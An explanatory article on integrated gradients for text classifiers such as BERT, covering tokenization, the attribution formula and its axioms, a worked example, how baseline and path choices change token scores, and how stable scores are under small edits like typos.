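# Integrated gradients for text classifiers: how tokens are scored, and how stable the scores are under small edits

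## What does it mean to say that a word mattered to a classifier?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on labelled examples. Nobody can look at those numbers and see why a particular review was classified as positive. Integrated gradients is a method for partly explaining such a decision. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* as a way to divide a network's output among the parts of its input. For text, each word gets a score for how far it counted towards or against the decision. A typo can change these scores even if the decision stays the same. What the scores mean is also less settled than the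 coloured highlights used to display them might suggest.

### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose a classifier built on BERT, a language network from 2018, is given this line from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers first train BERT to fill in missing words in ordinary text, then train it further on labelled examples of the task.

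The network does arithmetic, so the sentence has to be turned into numbers. A program called a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, according to *Domain Lexical Knowledge-based Word Embedding Learning for Text Classification under Small Data* (2025). Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split. *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, gives the example of "annoyingly", which might become "annoying" and "ly".

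Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, printed what BERT's tokenizer does to the film line. Eleven of its twelve words survive intact. "Communicates" is missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer takes the longest opening stretch that the vocabulary does contain, "communicate", and leaves "s" as a second piece. That makes thirteen tokens. ("Communicates" is hardly an exotic word. Rare here just means that it did not make the list.)

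The tokenizer then adds a marker at each end and replaces every token with its number in the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* uses a smaller relative of BERT trained on film reviews, whose vocabulary lists "hate" as number 5223. This number is only a label, which the first layer of the network uses to look up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that stands for the token. BERT then adds numbers for the token's position to this vector. The film line is now 15 such vectors, or 11,520 numbers in all. Gradient methods start from the embeddings because the numbers in them can be changed by small amounts, such as one percent, which is impossible with a word like "beautiful".

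Further layers then update each vector by mixing in information from the others, so the vector for "rather" now depends on the "beautiful" after it. After the last layer, the usual BERT classifier keeps only the vector at the opening marker. A small final stage turns that vector's 768 numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit.

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life", Hugging Face reports logits of −1.561 for negative and 1.612 for positive. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit, giving about 0.21 and 5.01, then divides each result by their sum. The positive class gets 5.01 / 5.22, or 96 percent. The same calculation gives the negative class 99.95 percent for "I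 hate this so much!"

### The gradient as a first measure

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, it is the coefficient. For example, a toy classifier might score a review as 2 times the number of "beautiful"s minus 3 times the number of "dull"s. The gradient for "beautiful" is 2 in every review, so each "beautiful" clearly adds 2 points to the score. People who debug linear models routinely multiply coefficients by input values to calculate these contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network, which makes gradient times input a reasonable place to start.

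Some evidence suggests that gradients pick out words that matter. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a single typo placed where the gradient was largest cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9 to 69.0 percent. Accuracy fell only to 91.7 percent when the typo was placed where the gradient was smallest, and to 86.1 percent when it was placed at random. These are averages over a test set, so the gradient could still be misleading for any one sentence.

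The gradient can badly understate an input's importance where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one variable: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the function rises from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 1. Past x = 1, it stays at 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient at x = 2 therefore assigns x no importance, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

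When a classifier is confident, its output probability barely responds to small changes in the logits. With two classes, a probability p changes with the gap between the logits at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.0005 for "I hate this so much!", where p is 99.95 percent. The gradient of the probability with respect to "hate" may therefore be tiny because "hate" has already pushed the probability close to 1. Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up gradients at many points between the actual text and a baseline, which is a reference input meant to carry no information.

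### Attribution, and deleting the word instead

An attribution is a set of scores, one per token, that measure each token's contribution to one output of the model on one input. For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). In text, each xᵢ is a single number in a token's embedding, so a token's score has to combine 768 of these contributions.

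That definition depends on what "contribution" means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat attribution narrowly, as a way to distribute credit or blame for one prediction. They distinguish it from causal effect, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened to change the input. A score of 0.3 for "beautiful" therefore does not guarantee that deleting the word will lower the output by 0.3.

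One way to measure how much a word mattered is to delete it and see how the classifier's output changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes running the model on the full text to get the probability p, running it again without token i to get pᵢ, and scoring the token as p − pᵢ. This method needs no gradients and is easy to follow.

Deleting a word can leave an unnatural sentence. Without "beautiful", the film line reads "communicates something rather about human nature", which no reviewer would write. If the probability drops, the missing praise may be the reason, or the network may be reacting to a kind of sentence absent from its training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the two causes as hard to disentangle. Deletion can also understate the importance of redundant words. If a review calls a film "beautiful and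 lovely", deleting either adjective may barely change the output, so both score close to zero even though together they determined the prediction. Replacing the word instead of deleting it repairs the grammar, but Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that this changes the interpretation, because the score now compares two words.

There are several defensible ways to define "this word mattered", and they give different results in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order. They conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them. That seems right, and it makes any single score hard to call wrong.

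### What people use the scores for

Debugging is the least controversial use of these scores. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a text classifier, the equivalent warning sign would be a high score on a word that should not affect the label.

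An auditor wants to know whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a demographic detail. Other people want the scores to justify the output to whoever has to act on it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees which part of a retinal image led to a diagnosis and can allow for the model's weaknesses.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Three virtues of an attribution are faithfulness, plausibility and stability. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people, and experimenters usually measure it as agreement with the words that humans mark as important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate these two. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability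 Methods*, define stability, which many papers call robustness, as the requirement that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations.

An attribution can be faithful even if it looks absurd. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, and integrated gradients identified "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions, as in one about the basketball player Charles Oakley. No human would pick that word as a sign of a yes/no question. If the score is right, the network had learned an accidental pattern in its training data, and developers needed the implausible attribution to see it.

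An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is the more dangerous kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works. For Jacovi and Goldberg, perhaps the worst case is a judge who mistakes such highlights for the real reasons behind a prediction about reoffending.

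Neither stability nor faithfulness guarantees the other. A fixed list that always gives "beautiful" a high score and "about" a low one would be perfectly stable and quite plausible, but its scores would not depend on the classifier at all. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates the opposite case with a decision tree, which sends each input down one branch or another depending on whether a feature is above a threshold. If the threshold is 3, two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, land on different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A faithful explanation therefore has to differ between the two inputs.

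Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because nobody has an independent record of what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one assumption used in the field, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Anyone who accepts it must count an unstable attribution as unfaithful. A decision tree gives a reason to be cautious about this assumption, because two nearly identical inputs can follow different branches to the same class, so the reasoning differs even though the decisions match.

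### Small edits, and why they cause worry

For text, "similar inputs" usually means a sentence before and after a small edit, one that changes a few characters or words and that a human reader would say leaves the meaning intact. These are the usual kinds, applied to the film line:

| Edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character swap | Two adjacent letters trade places | nature → natrue |
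| Character replacement | A different letter takes the place of one letter | nature → natuke |
| Insertion | An extra letter appears | nature → natmure |
| Keyboard typo | The letter on a neighbouring key takes the place of the right one | nature → natuee |
| Synonym | A word of similar meaning takes the place of another | beautiful → lovely |
| Paraphrase | The wording of a whole phrase changes | loves its characters → is fond of the people in it |

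Studies use different names for these edits. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) uses "charswap" for what the table calls character replacement. Each edit also needs to be checked for whether it preserves the meaning. Misspellings are fairly safe, since people read misspelt text without much effort, according to psychological research cited in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025). Automatic synonyms are riskier. In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, "an artful intelligent film" becomes "an disingenous sound film", which is no longer obviously praise.

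A person reading quickly may not notice the typo in "natuee". Kumar and colleagues show that BERT's tokenizer, which doesn't have "natuee" in its vocabulary, splits it into "nat", "ue" and "e", so three embeddings replace the one for the correctly spelled word. This sometimes changes the predicted class. It is more puzzling when a label-preserving edit, one that leaves the predicted class the same, changes the attributions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found an example of this using images and plain gradients. They searched for a slight alteration to a photograph that would change the explanation as much as possible. A person can hardly tell the original from the altered version, and the network labelled both "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two explanations looked very different.

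People who read one attribution tend to generalise from it. A developer who sees a high score on "beautiful" will expect the word to count for about as much in the next, nearly identical review, and an auditor who clears a model after checking a few sentences assumes something similar. If a typo in "nature" moves the credit from "beautiful" to "characters", they can't rely on that assumption. A user who was given the first attribution as the reason for a decision could fairly ask why the second isn't the reason. Marjanović and colleagues add that explanations can lead people to rely too heavily on a model, so it's important to know when to trust a particular explanation.

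How stable the scores should be probably depends on what they are used for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer who wants to trace an output exactly back to the input should accept scores that include the model's quirks, even if they are erratic. When the goal is to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models, they think the explanation should include only what the model uses consistently across neighbouring inputs, and may even need to be more stable than the model.

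## How does integrated gradients give each token a score?

Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a baseline to the actual text and scores each token by how much of the output's change comes from its embedding. For the saturated function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), Sundararajan and colleagues replace the misleading gradient of 0 at x = 2 with the average gradient between a baseline of 0 and x = 2. That average is 0.5, because the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

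### The formula, term by term

For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th input number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is one output of the classifier, such as the probability of "positive". The number α runs from 0 to 1 and marks how far the input has moved from the baseline. At α = 0.3, x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of 70 percent baseline and 30 percent actual input. These blends form the path, which is straight because all the numbers change in proportion. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient with respect to the i-th number at one blend, and the integral averages it over all of them. The factor in front is how much the i-th number changes from baseline to input, so a number that is the same in both scores exactly 0, whatever its gradient.

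In text, the blends are not themselves texts. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which the embeddings are all zeros, so halfway along the path "beautiful" is a vector with half of each of its usual numbers. No token in the vocabulary has that vector, but the network can still calculate an output and a gradient for it. (The next section takes up other baselines and paths.)

### From an integral to a sum

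Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at m evenly spaced points and taking the average:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

For the saturating function, five steps fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps the score is 0.96, and with 101 steps it is 0.99.

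Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the true value. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000, because its output is highly nonlinear along the path. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used 50 steps on a classifier of toxic comments. Because they calculated attributions throughout training, going down to 10 steps cut the training time from 30 minutes to 6.

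The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets anyone check the result. When α grows by a tiny amount, each input number moves by that amount times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the output changes by the sum of these movements, each multiplied by its gradient. Adding up these changes along the whole path gives F(x) − F(x′), and each input number's score is its share of that total. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and take more steps if they differ. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the gap for each sample as a "completeness delta", which would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for the five-step calculation above.

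A small gap doesn't guarantee that each token's score is accurate, because errors in different tokens' scores can cancel out in the total. The check also doesn't measure faithfulness, since scores from a differently shaped path between the same two endpoints would pass it too.

The proof of completeness needs care with networks that contain ReLU, whose gradient jumps at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both assumptions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so its gradients would add up to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that have a limit on their steepness and a gradient at almost every point of the path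 itself. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails the second condition on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal all along that line, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it and the scores are undefined. With hundreds of embedding numbers per token, an exact tie along the whole path is extremely unlikely.

### One score per token

The film line from the previous section enters BERT as 11,520 numbers, and the formula gives each of them a score. Liu and Avci treat all the embeddings as one joined input and define a token's score as the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) writes the same sum as a dot product, multiplying each number in the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline embedding by its average gradient and adding the results. For the film line, this gives 15 scores, one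 for each of the thirteen tokens and two markers. Adding the scores of "communicate" and "s" gives a score for the whole word. Adding scores together this way doesn't change their total, so completeness holds for tokens and words too.

Summing lets positive and negative scores cancel. If an embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the token would get 0. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which would give the same token 0.71. But that result can never be negative, so it can't show that a word counted against a class, and the token scores no longer add up to the change in the output. The plain sum also doesn't depend on how the axes of the embedding space are chosen, which is useful because a single embedding number usually has no meaning of its own. Rotating the axes (while adjusting the network to match) would change all 768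 scores but not their sum.

Token scores can show which word is behind a prediction. For example, Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" only 0.085, and integrated gradients assigned most of the 0.915 to the word "gay". Across the test set, "gay" had an average score of 0.272, compared with −0.002 for the whole vocabulary. Liu and Avci then trained the classifier with a penalty for non-zero scores on words for identity groups. The probability for "I am gay" fell to 0.141, almost the same as the 0.144 for "I am straight", and accuracy on the original task did not fall.

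### A worked example: "a touching film"

Suppose a toy classifier gives each word a fixed contribution, adds these to get a total S, and outputs sigmoid(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), the two-class version of softmax. For "a touching film", let the contributions be 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4. Then S is 2.6 and the probability of "positive" is 0.931. With the all-zero baseline, every contribution is 0, so S is 0 and the output is 0.5. The three words' scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, 0.431.

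At a point α on the path, each word contributes a fraction α of its full amount, and the total is αS. The output depends only on this total, so at any given point its gradient is the same for all three contributions. Averaged over the path, that gradient is the total rise divided by the total distance, or (sigmoid(S) − 0.5)/S, which is about 0.166. A word with contribution c therefore scores

(c/S) × (sigmoid(S) − 0.5)

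Each word's score is its share of S multiplied by the rise in the output. The table compares these scores with the two simpler measures from the previous section, gradient times input and the drop in probability when the word is missing.

| Word | Contribution to S | Gradient times input | Drop on deletion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| touching | 2.0 | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.331 |
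| film | 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Total | 2.6 | 0.167 | 0.330 | 0.431 |

(The totals come from unrounded values.) Only the last column adds up to the rise to be explained. Gradient times input falls short because the sigmoid is flattening at 2.6, and the shortfall grows as the evidence gets stronger. If "touching" contributed 6.0 instead of 2.0, its gradient times input would fall from 0.129 to 0.008, while its integrated gradients score would rise from 0.331 to 0.453.

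A word's score is not a prediction of how the output changes when the word is deleted. In the deletion column, removing "touching" lowers the output by 0.285, less than its score of 0.331. Each score also depends on S, and so on every other word in the sentence, which means that editing one word can change the scores of the others.

### Axioms, and a link to sharing costs

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, which are conditions that any good attribution method should meet. They had looked for an experimental test but could not devise one that separated flaws in the attribution method from other causes of a poor result. For example, if deleting the top-scoring inputs fails to lower the output, the attribution method may be at fault, the model may behave oddly, or the deletion may have produced an input unlike anything in the training data.

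Under the sensitivity axiom, if the input and the baseline differ in only one number and their outputs differ, that number must get a non-zero score. In the saturation example, the plain gradient violates this axiom at x = 2. Under a companion axiom, often called dummy, a number with no effect on the function must score 0.

Implementation invariance says that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same scores, however differently their layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of small networks as an example:

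- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ whenever x₁ is below 1, but the outer ReLU turns both results into 0 there, so the outputs always match. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods, score the two networks differently. They work backwards through the layers using the ratio of one large change to another instead of a gradient, and such ratios do not combine from layer to layer as gradients do. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT turns into integrated gradients as these changes become ever smaller.

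Linearity requires, for example, that if a classifier's output is the average of two other classifiers' outputs, its scores are the averages of theirs. Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the text and the baseline. In a classifier that simply adds up the word embeddings, two occurrences of "beautiful" would have to get the same score.

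Completeness, the last condition, makes the scores usable as amounts. In their chemistry example, Sundararajan and colleagues added up scores by group and reported that bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 percent of one prediction, and all other pairs for −3 percent. They also said that completeness implies sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) corrects this claim. The implication holds for integrated gradients because a number that does not change scores 0, so if only one number changes, it must receive credit for the whole change in the prediction. Other methods could satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity by crediting a number that did not change.

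Economists had met the same problem long before, when working out how to split the cost of a shared project if the total depends on how much each participant demands. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution that amounts to growing the project from nothing to full size, with all demands in proportion, and charging each participant the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same method, with the classifier's output in place of cost and embedding numbers in place of demands.

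The Shapley value, an alternative method also from cost sharing, adds the participants one at a time at full size, records how much each one changes the total, and averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path and so the only one limiting the output. The Shapley value gives each input a half, because neither can raise the minimum until the other has been added. They admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection is stronger, because even thirteen tokens can be added in about 6.2 billion orders, so anyone using Shapley values on text has to sample or find a shortcut.

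### Is it the only method that qualifies?

A path method adds up gradients along a path from baseline to input, whether straight or bent. Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about path methods that do not hold as stated. The first, for which they cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Together, these claims would have made integrated gradients the one correct choice among methods that use a single path.

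Friedman's theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A classifier's output can fall as well as rise, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that methods the theorem was supposed to exclude then satisfy the axioms. Take F = x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). One path goes anticlockwise all the way round the unit square, then along the bottom again and up the right-hand side. It gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But Friedman's theorem covers only paths that never double back. Raising either input never lowers F, so neither those paths nor an average of them could produce a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms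 is at least an average over paths of some kind.

Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the symmetry claim. The axiom applies only when two inputs share both their baseline value and their actual value, so a path can bend whenever they don't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example in which the i-th number is at x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²) at time t. Two numbers that each travel a distance of 1 move at the same rate. If one of them travels only 0.5, it has already covered 84 percent of its distance when the other is halfway, so the path is bent, but the symmetry axiom doesn't apply to this case. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it. Still, two embedding numbers are almost never exactly equal, so the symmetry axiom puts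 very little constraint on the scores of an actual text. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) nevertheless repeats the original claim.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, then no input may get a negative score. This axiom, together with completeness, linearity and dummy, leaves exactly the methods that average over paths without doubling back. That family still includes the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn went further and found several sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies:

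| Methods considered | Conditions that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single path that never doubles back | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, on very smooth functions | A fixed rule for splitting product terms, and a continuity condition |

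Affine scale invariance requires that changing a feature's units leave the scores unchanged, so a model that takes temperatures in Celsius should get the same scores as its equivalent in Fahrenheit. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of distance is at least as large too. For networks with ReLU, this set of conditions also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that works without gradients. The continuity condition requires that as polynomials approximate a function more closely, their scores approach the function's scores.

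The example "a touching film" uses the proportionality rule, which says that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's score must be proportional to that input's size. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain it with investors who pool their money and split the return in proportion to what each put in. They concede that the rule looks more natural there than in machine learning. BERT is not a function of a simple sum, so few people would have a strong opinion on the rule before seeing what it implies.

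Another argument for the straight-line path uses a change of coordinates. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers rotating the axes so that the whole input lies along one of them. Every other coordinate is then 0, and the post argues that those coordinates should score 0 as well. A path that leaves the straight line would change some of them and could give them credit. The argument is attractive for embeddings, because their axes are arbitrary. However, the proof is only a sketch, and it relies on Friedman's theorem without the extra assumption that Lundstrom and colleagues showed to be necessary.

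The repaired uniqueness results still depend on which path and axioms one accepts. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that once the path is fixed, adding up gradients along it is the only way to divide the credit under their axioms, so the remaining disagreement is about which path to take. A commenter on Apollo Research's post sees no need for the completeness axiom and doubts that any sensible method could satisfy it. The reply argues that scores without some such bound would hardly be attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think there is unlikely to be a single best method, because no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey cite a similar impossibility result for attribution.

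These axioms constrain how the scores for one input add up and how they relate to the scores for another function or another choice of units. They don't limit how much the scores can differ between a text and a slightly different one, so a method can satisfy all of them and still give very different scores before and after a typo.

### What happens to words that work together

Integrated gradients splits a product equally between its two factors when both start at 0. Suppose the output contains a term uv, where u comes from one word and v from another. At a point α on the path, the two values are αu and αv, so the gradient with respect to u is αv. Its average over the path is v/2, and multiplying by the distance u gives uv/2. The same calculation for v also gives uv/2. The words get equal scores even when u and v are very different. For example, if u = 0.1 and v = 10, each word gets 0.5.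 For u = v = 1, Lerma and Lucas show one score as the area under the path across the unit square and the other as the area above it. These areas are equal because the path is the square's diagonal.

When inputs are raised to powers and multiplied together, integrated gradients divides the score in proportion to the exponents. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example, x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, with both inputs measured from the baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the score, whereas the Shapley value would give each input half. Integrated gradients seems fairer here because it counts how many times each input is multiplied, although both methods split a plain product like uv equally.

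An equal split gives scores that add up to the correct total but hides the interaction between the words. Suppose a toy classifier's raw score for "positive" is 2v − 3uv, where v goes from 0 to 1 as "good" appears and u goes from 0 to 1 as "not" appears. "Good" alone scores 2, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. For "not good", the product term of −3 splits into −1.5 for each word, so "not" gets −1.5 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The 0.5 suggests that "good" counted in favour of the positive class, but deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the raw score from −1 to 0.

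A different classifier with the raw score 0.5v − 1.5u gives "not good" the same output and the same two token scores. It does not model negation. It adds 0.5 for "good" and subtracts 1.5 for "not", whatever else is in the sentence. The token scores for this phrase therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers, even though the first gives "good" on its own a 2 and the second gives it 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. Researchers interested in interactions have to measure them separately. For instance, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses integrated gradients to score single tokens but another method to score pairs. That method applies a similar calculation to the network's attention links, the connections that carry information from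 one token's vector to another's.

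## Which choices by the user change the scores?

Two people can run integrated gradients on the same sentence and classifier and get different scores, because each must choose a baseline, a path, a number of steps, an output to explain and a way to turn each token's 768 numbers into one score. The choice of baseline alone can flip the sign of a score. In the example "a touching film" from the previous section, the baseline contributed nothing, and "a" scored 0.033, "touching" 0.331 and "film" 0.066. Suppose the baseline is a filler token that leans slightly positive and contributes 0.3 in each of the three positions. The total now runs from 0.9 to 2.6 and the probability from 0.711 to 0.931. "Touching" scores 0.220, "film" 0.013 and "a" −0.013. "A" now counts against the positive class because it contributes less than the filler.

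### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline where the output is close to zero and the input carries no signal. The first condition isn't enough on its own. They point out that someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The photograph still shows a microscope, and using it as a baseline could leave traces of that in the scores. (With two classes, the output can't be near zero for both, because the probabilities add up to 1. A neutral baseline gives each class 0.5.)

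For text, Sundararajan et al. (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend the zero vector as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero-length embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They concede that all zeros is not a valid text input, whereas a black image is a valid image. The network was not trained on this input, so nothing guarantees that its output there is neutral. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, adds that the zero vector could lie very close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning.

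The padding token, which developers use to bring short texts up to a common length, is in the vocabulary. Enguehard distrusts it as a baseline because its embedding has had no training and could be close to some words and far from others. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) suspect instead that training does change the embedding. All three researchers prefer the mask token, which replaces the words that BERT has to guess in the first stage of its training. Enguehard expects the mask token's embedding to be about equally close to all words because the token has stood in for so many different ones.

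Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a classifier's output on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for mask and 0.80 for padding, and with 100 tokens it was 0.07 for mask and 1.12 for padding. The mask output was higher in shorter texts. It was 0.48 with ten tokens and 1.36 with a single token, about the same as for padding. So the mask token is close to neutral only in longer texts.

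Another possible baseline is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. Each token's score would then depend on how the token differs from a typical one, which is easy to interpret if the classifier just adds up embeddings. But like the zero vector, the average doesn't correspond to a real token.

The choice makes a large difference. Enguehard tested BERT and two of its relatives, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on three sets of film reviews. One measure was comprehensiveness, which is how much removing the top-scoring 20 percent of tokens lowers the probability of the predicted class, on average. Switching from padding to mask raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. For DistilBERT on IMDb reviews, it rose from 0.186 to 0.534.

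Log-odds, another of Enguehard's measures, is harder to interpret. It is the average change in the log probability when filler replaces the top-scoring words, so more negative is better. Gradient times input does not use a baseline, yet when the baseline was switched, its log-odds for BERT on one dataset moved from −0.454 to −0.263, while its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092. Presumably the test uses the baseline token as filler. Comprehensiveness therefore seems the safer guide here, though the shortened sentences it relies on may be unnatural.

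The user also chooses whether the baseline keeps the markers at the start and end of the text. Sundararajan and colleagues left them unchanged in the baseline for their translation network. The markers then score 0, and the whole change in output is divided among the words. If the baseline replaces the markers too, part of the change is assigned to them.

### Paths that stay near real words

The baseline is only one end of the path. Halfway along a straight line, every word is a blend that the network has never seen, and the gradient there may say little about how the network treats real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore bend the path so that it passes close to real words. For each word, their algorithm starts at the actual embedding and works back towards the baseline:

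1. Look up the nearest words in the vocabulary (500 of them in the main tests).
2. Choose one as an anchor. One version takes the word that needs the least adjustment for all its numbers to lie between those of the current word and those of the baseline. Another takes the word with the most numbers already in that range.
3. Reset any numbers outside the range to values slightly closer to the baseline than the current word's.
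4. Use the adjusted vector as a point on the path, and repeat from the anchor.

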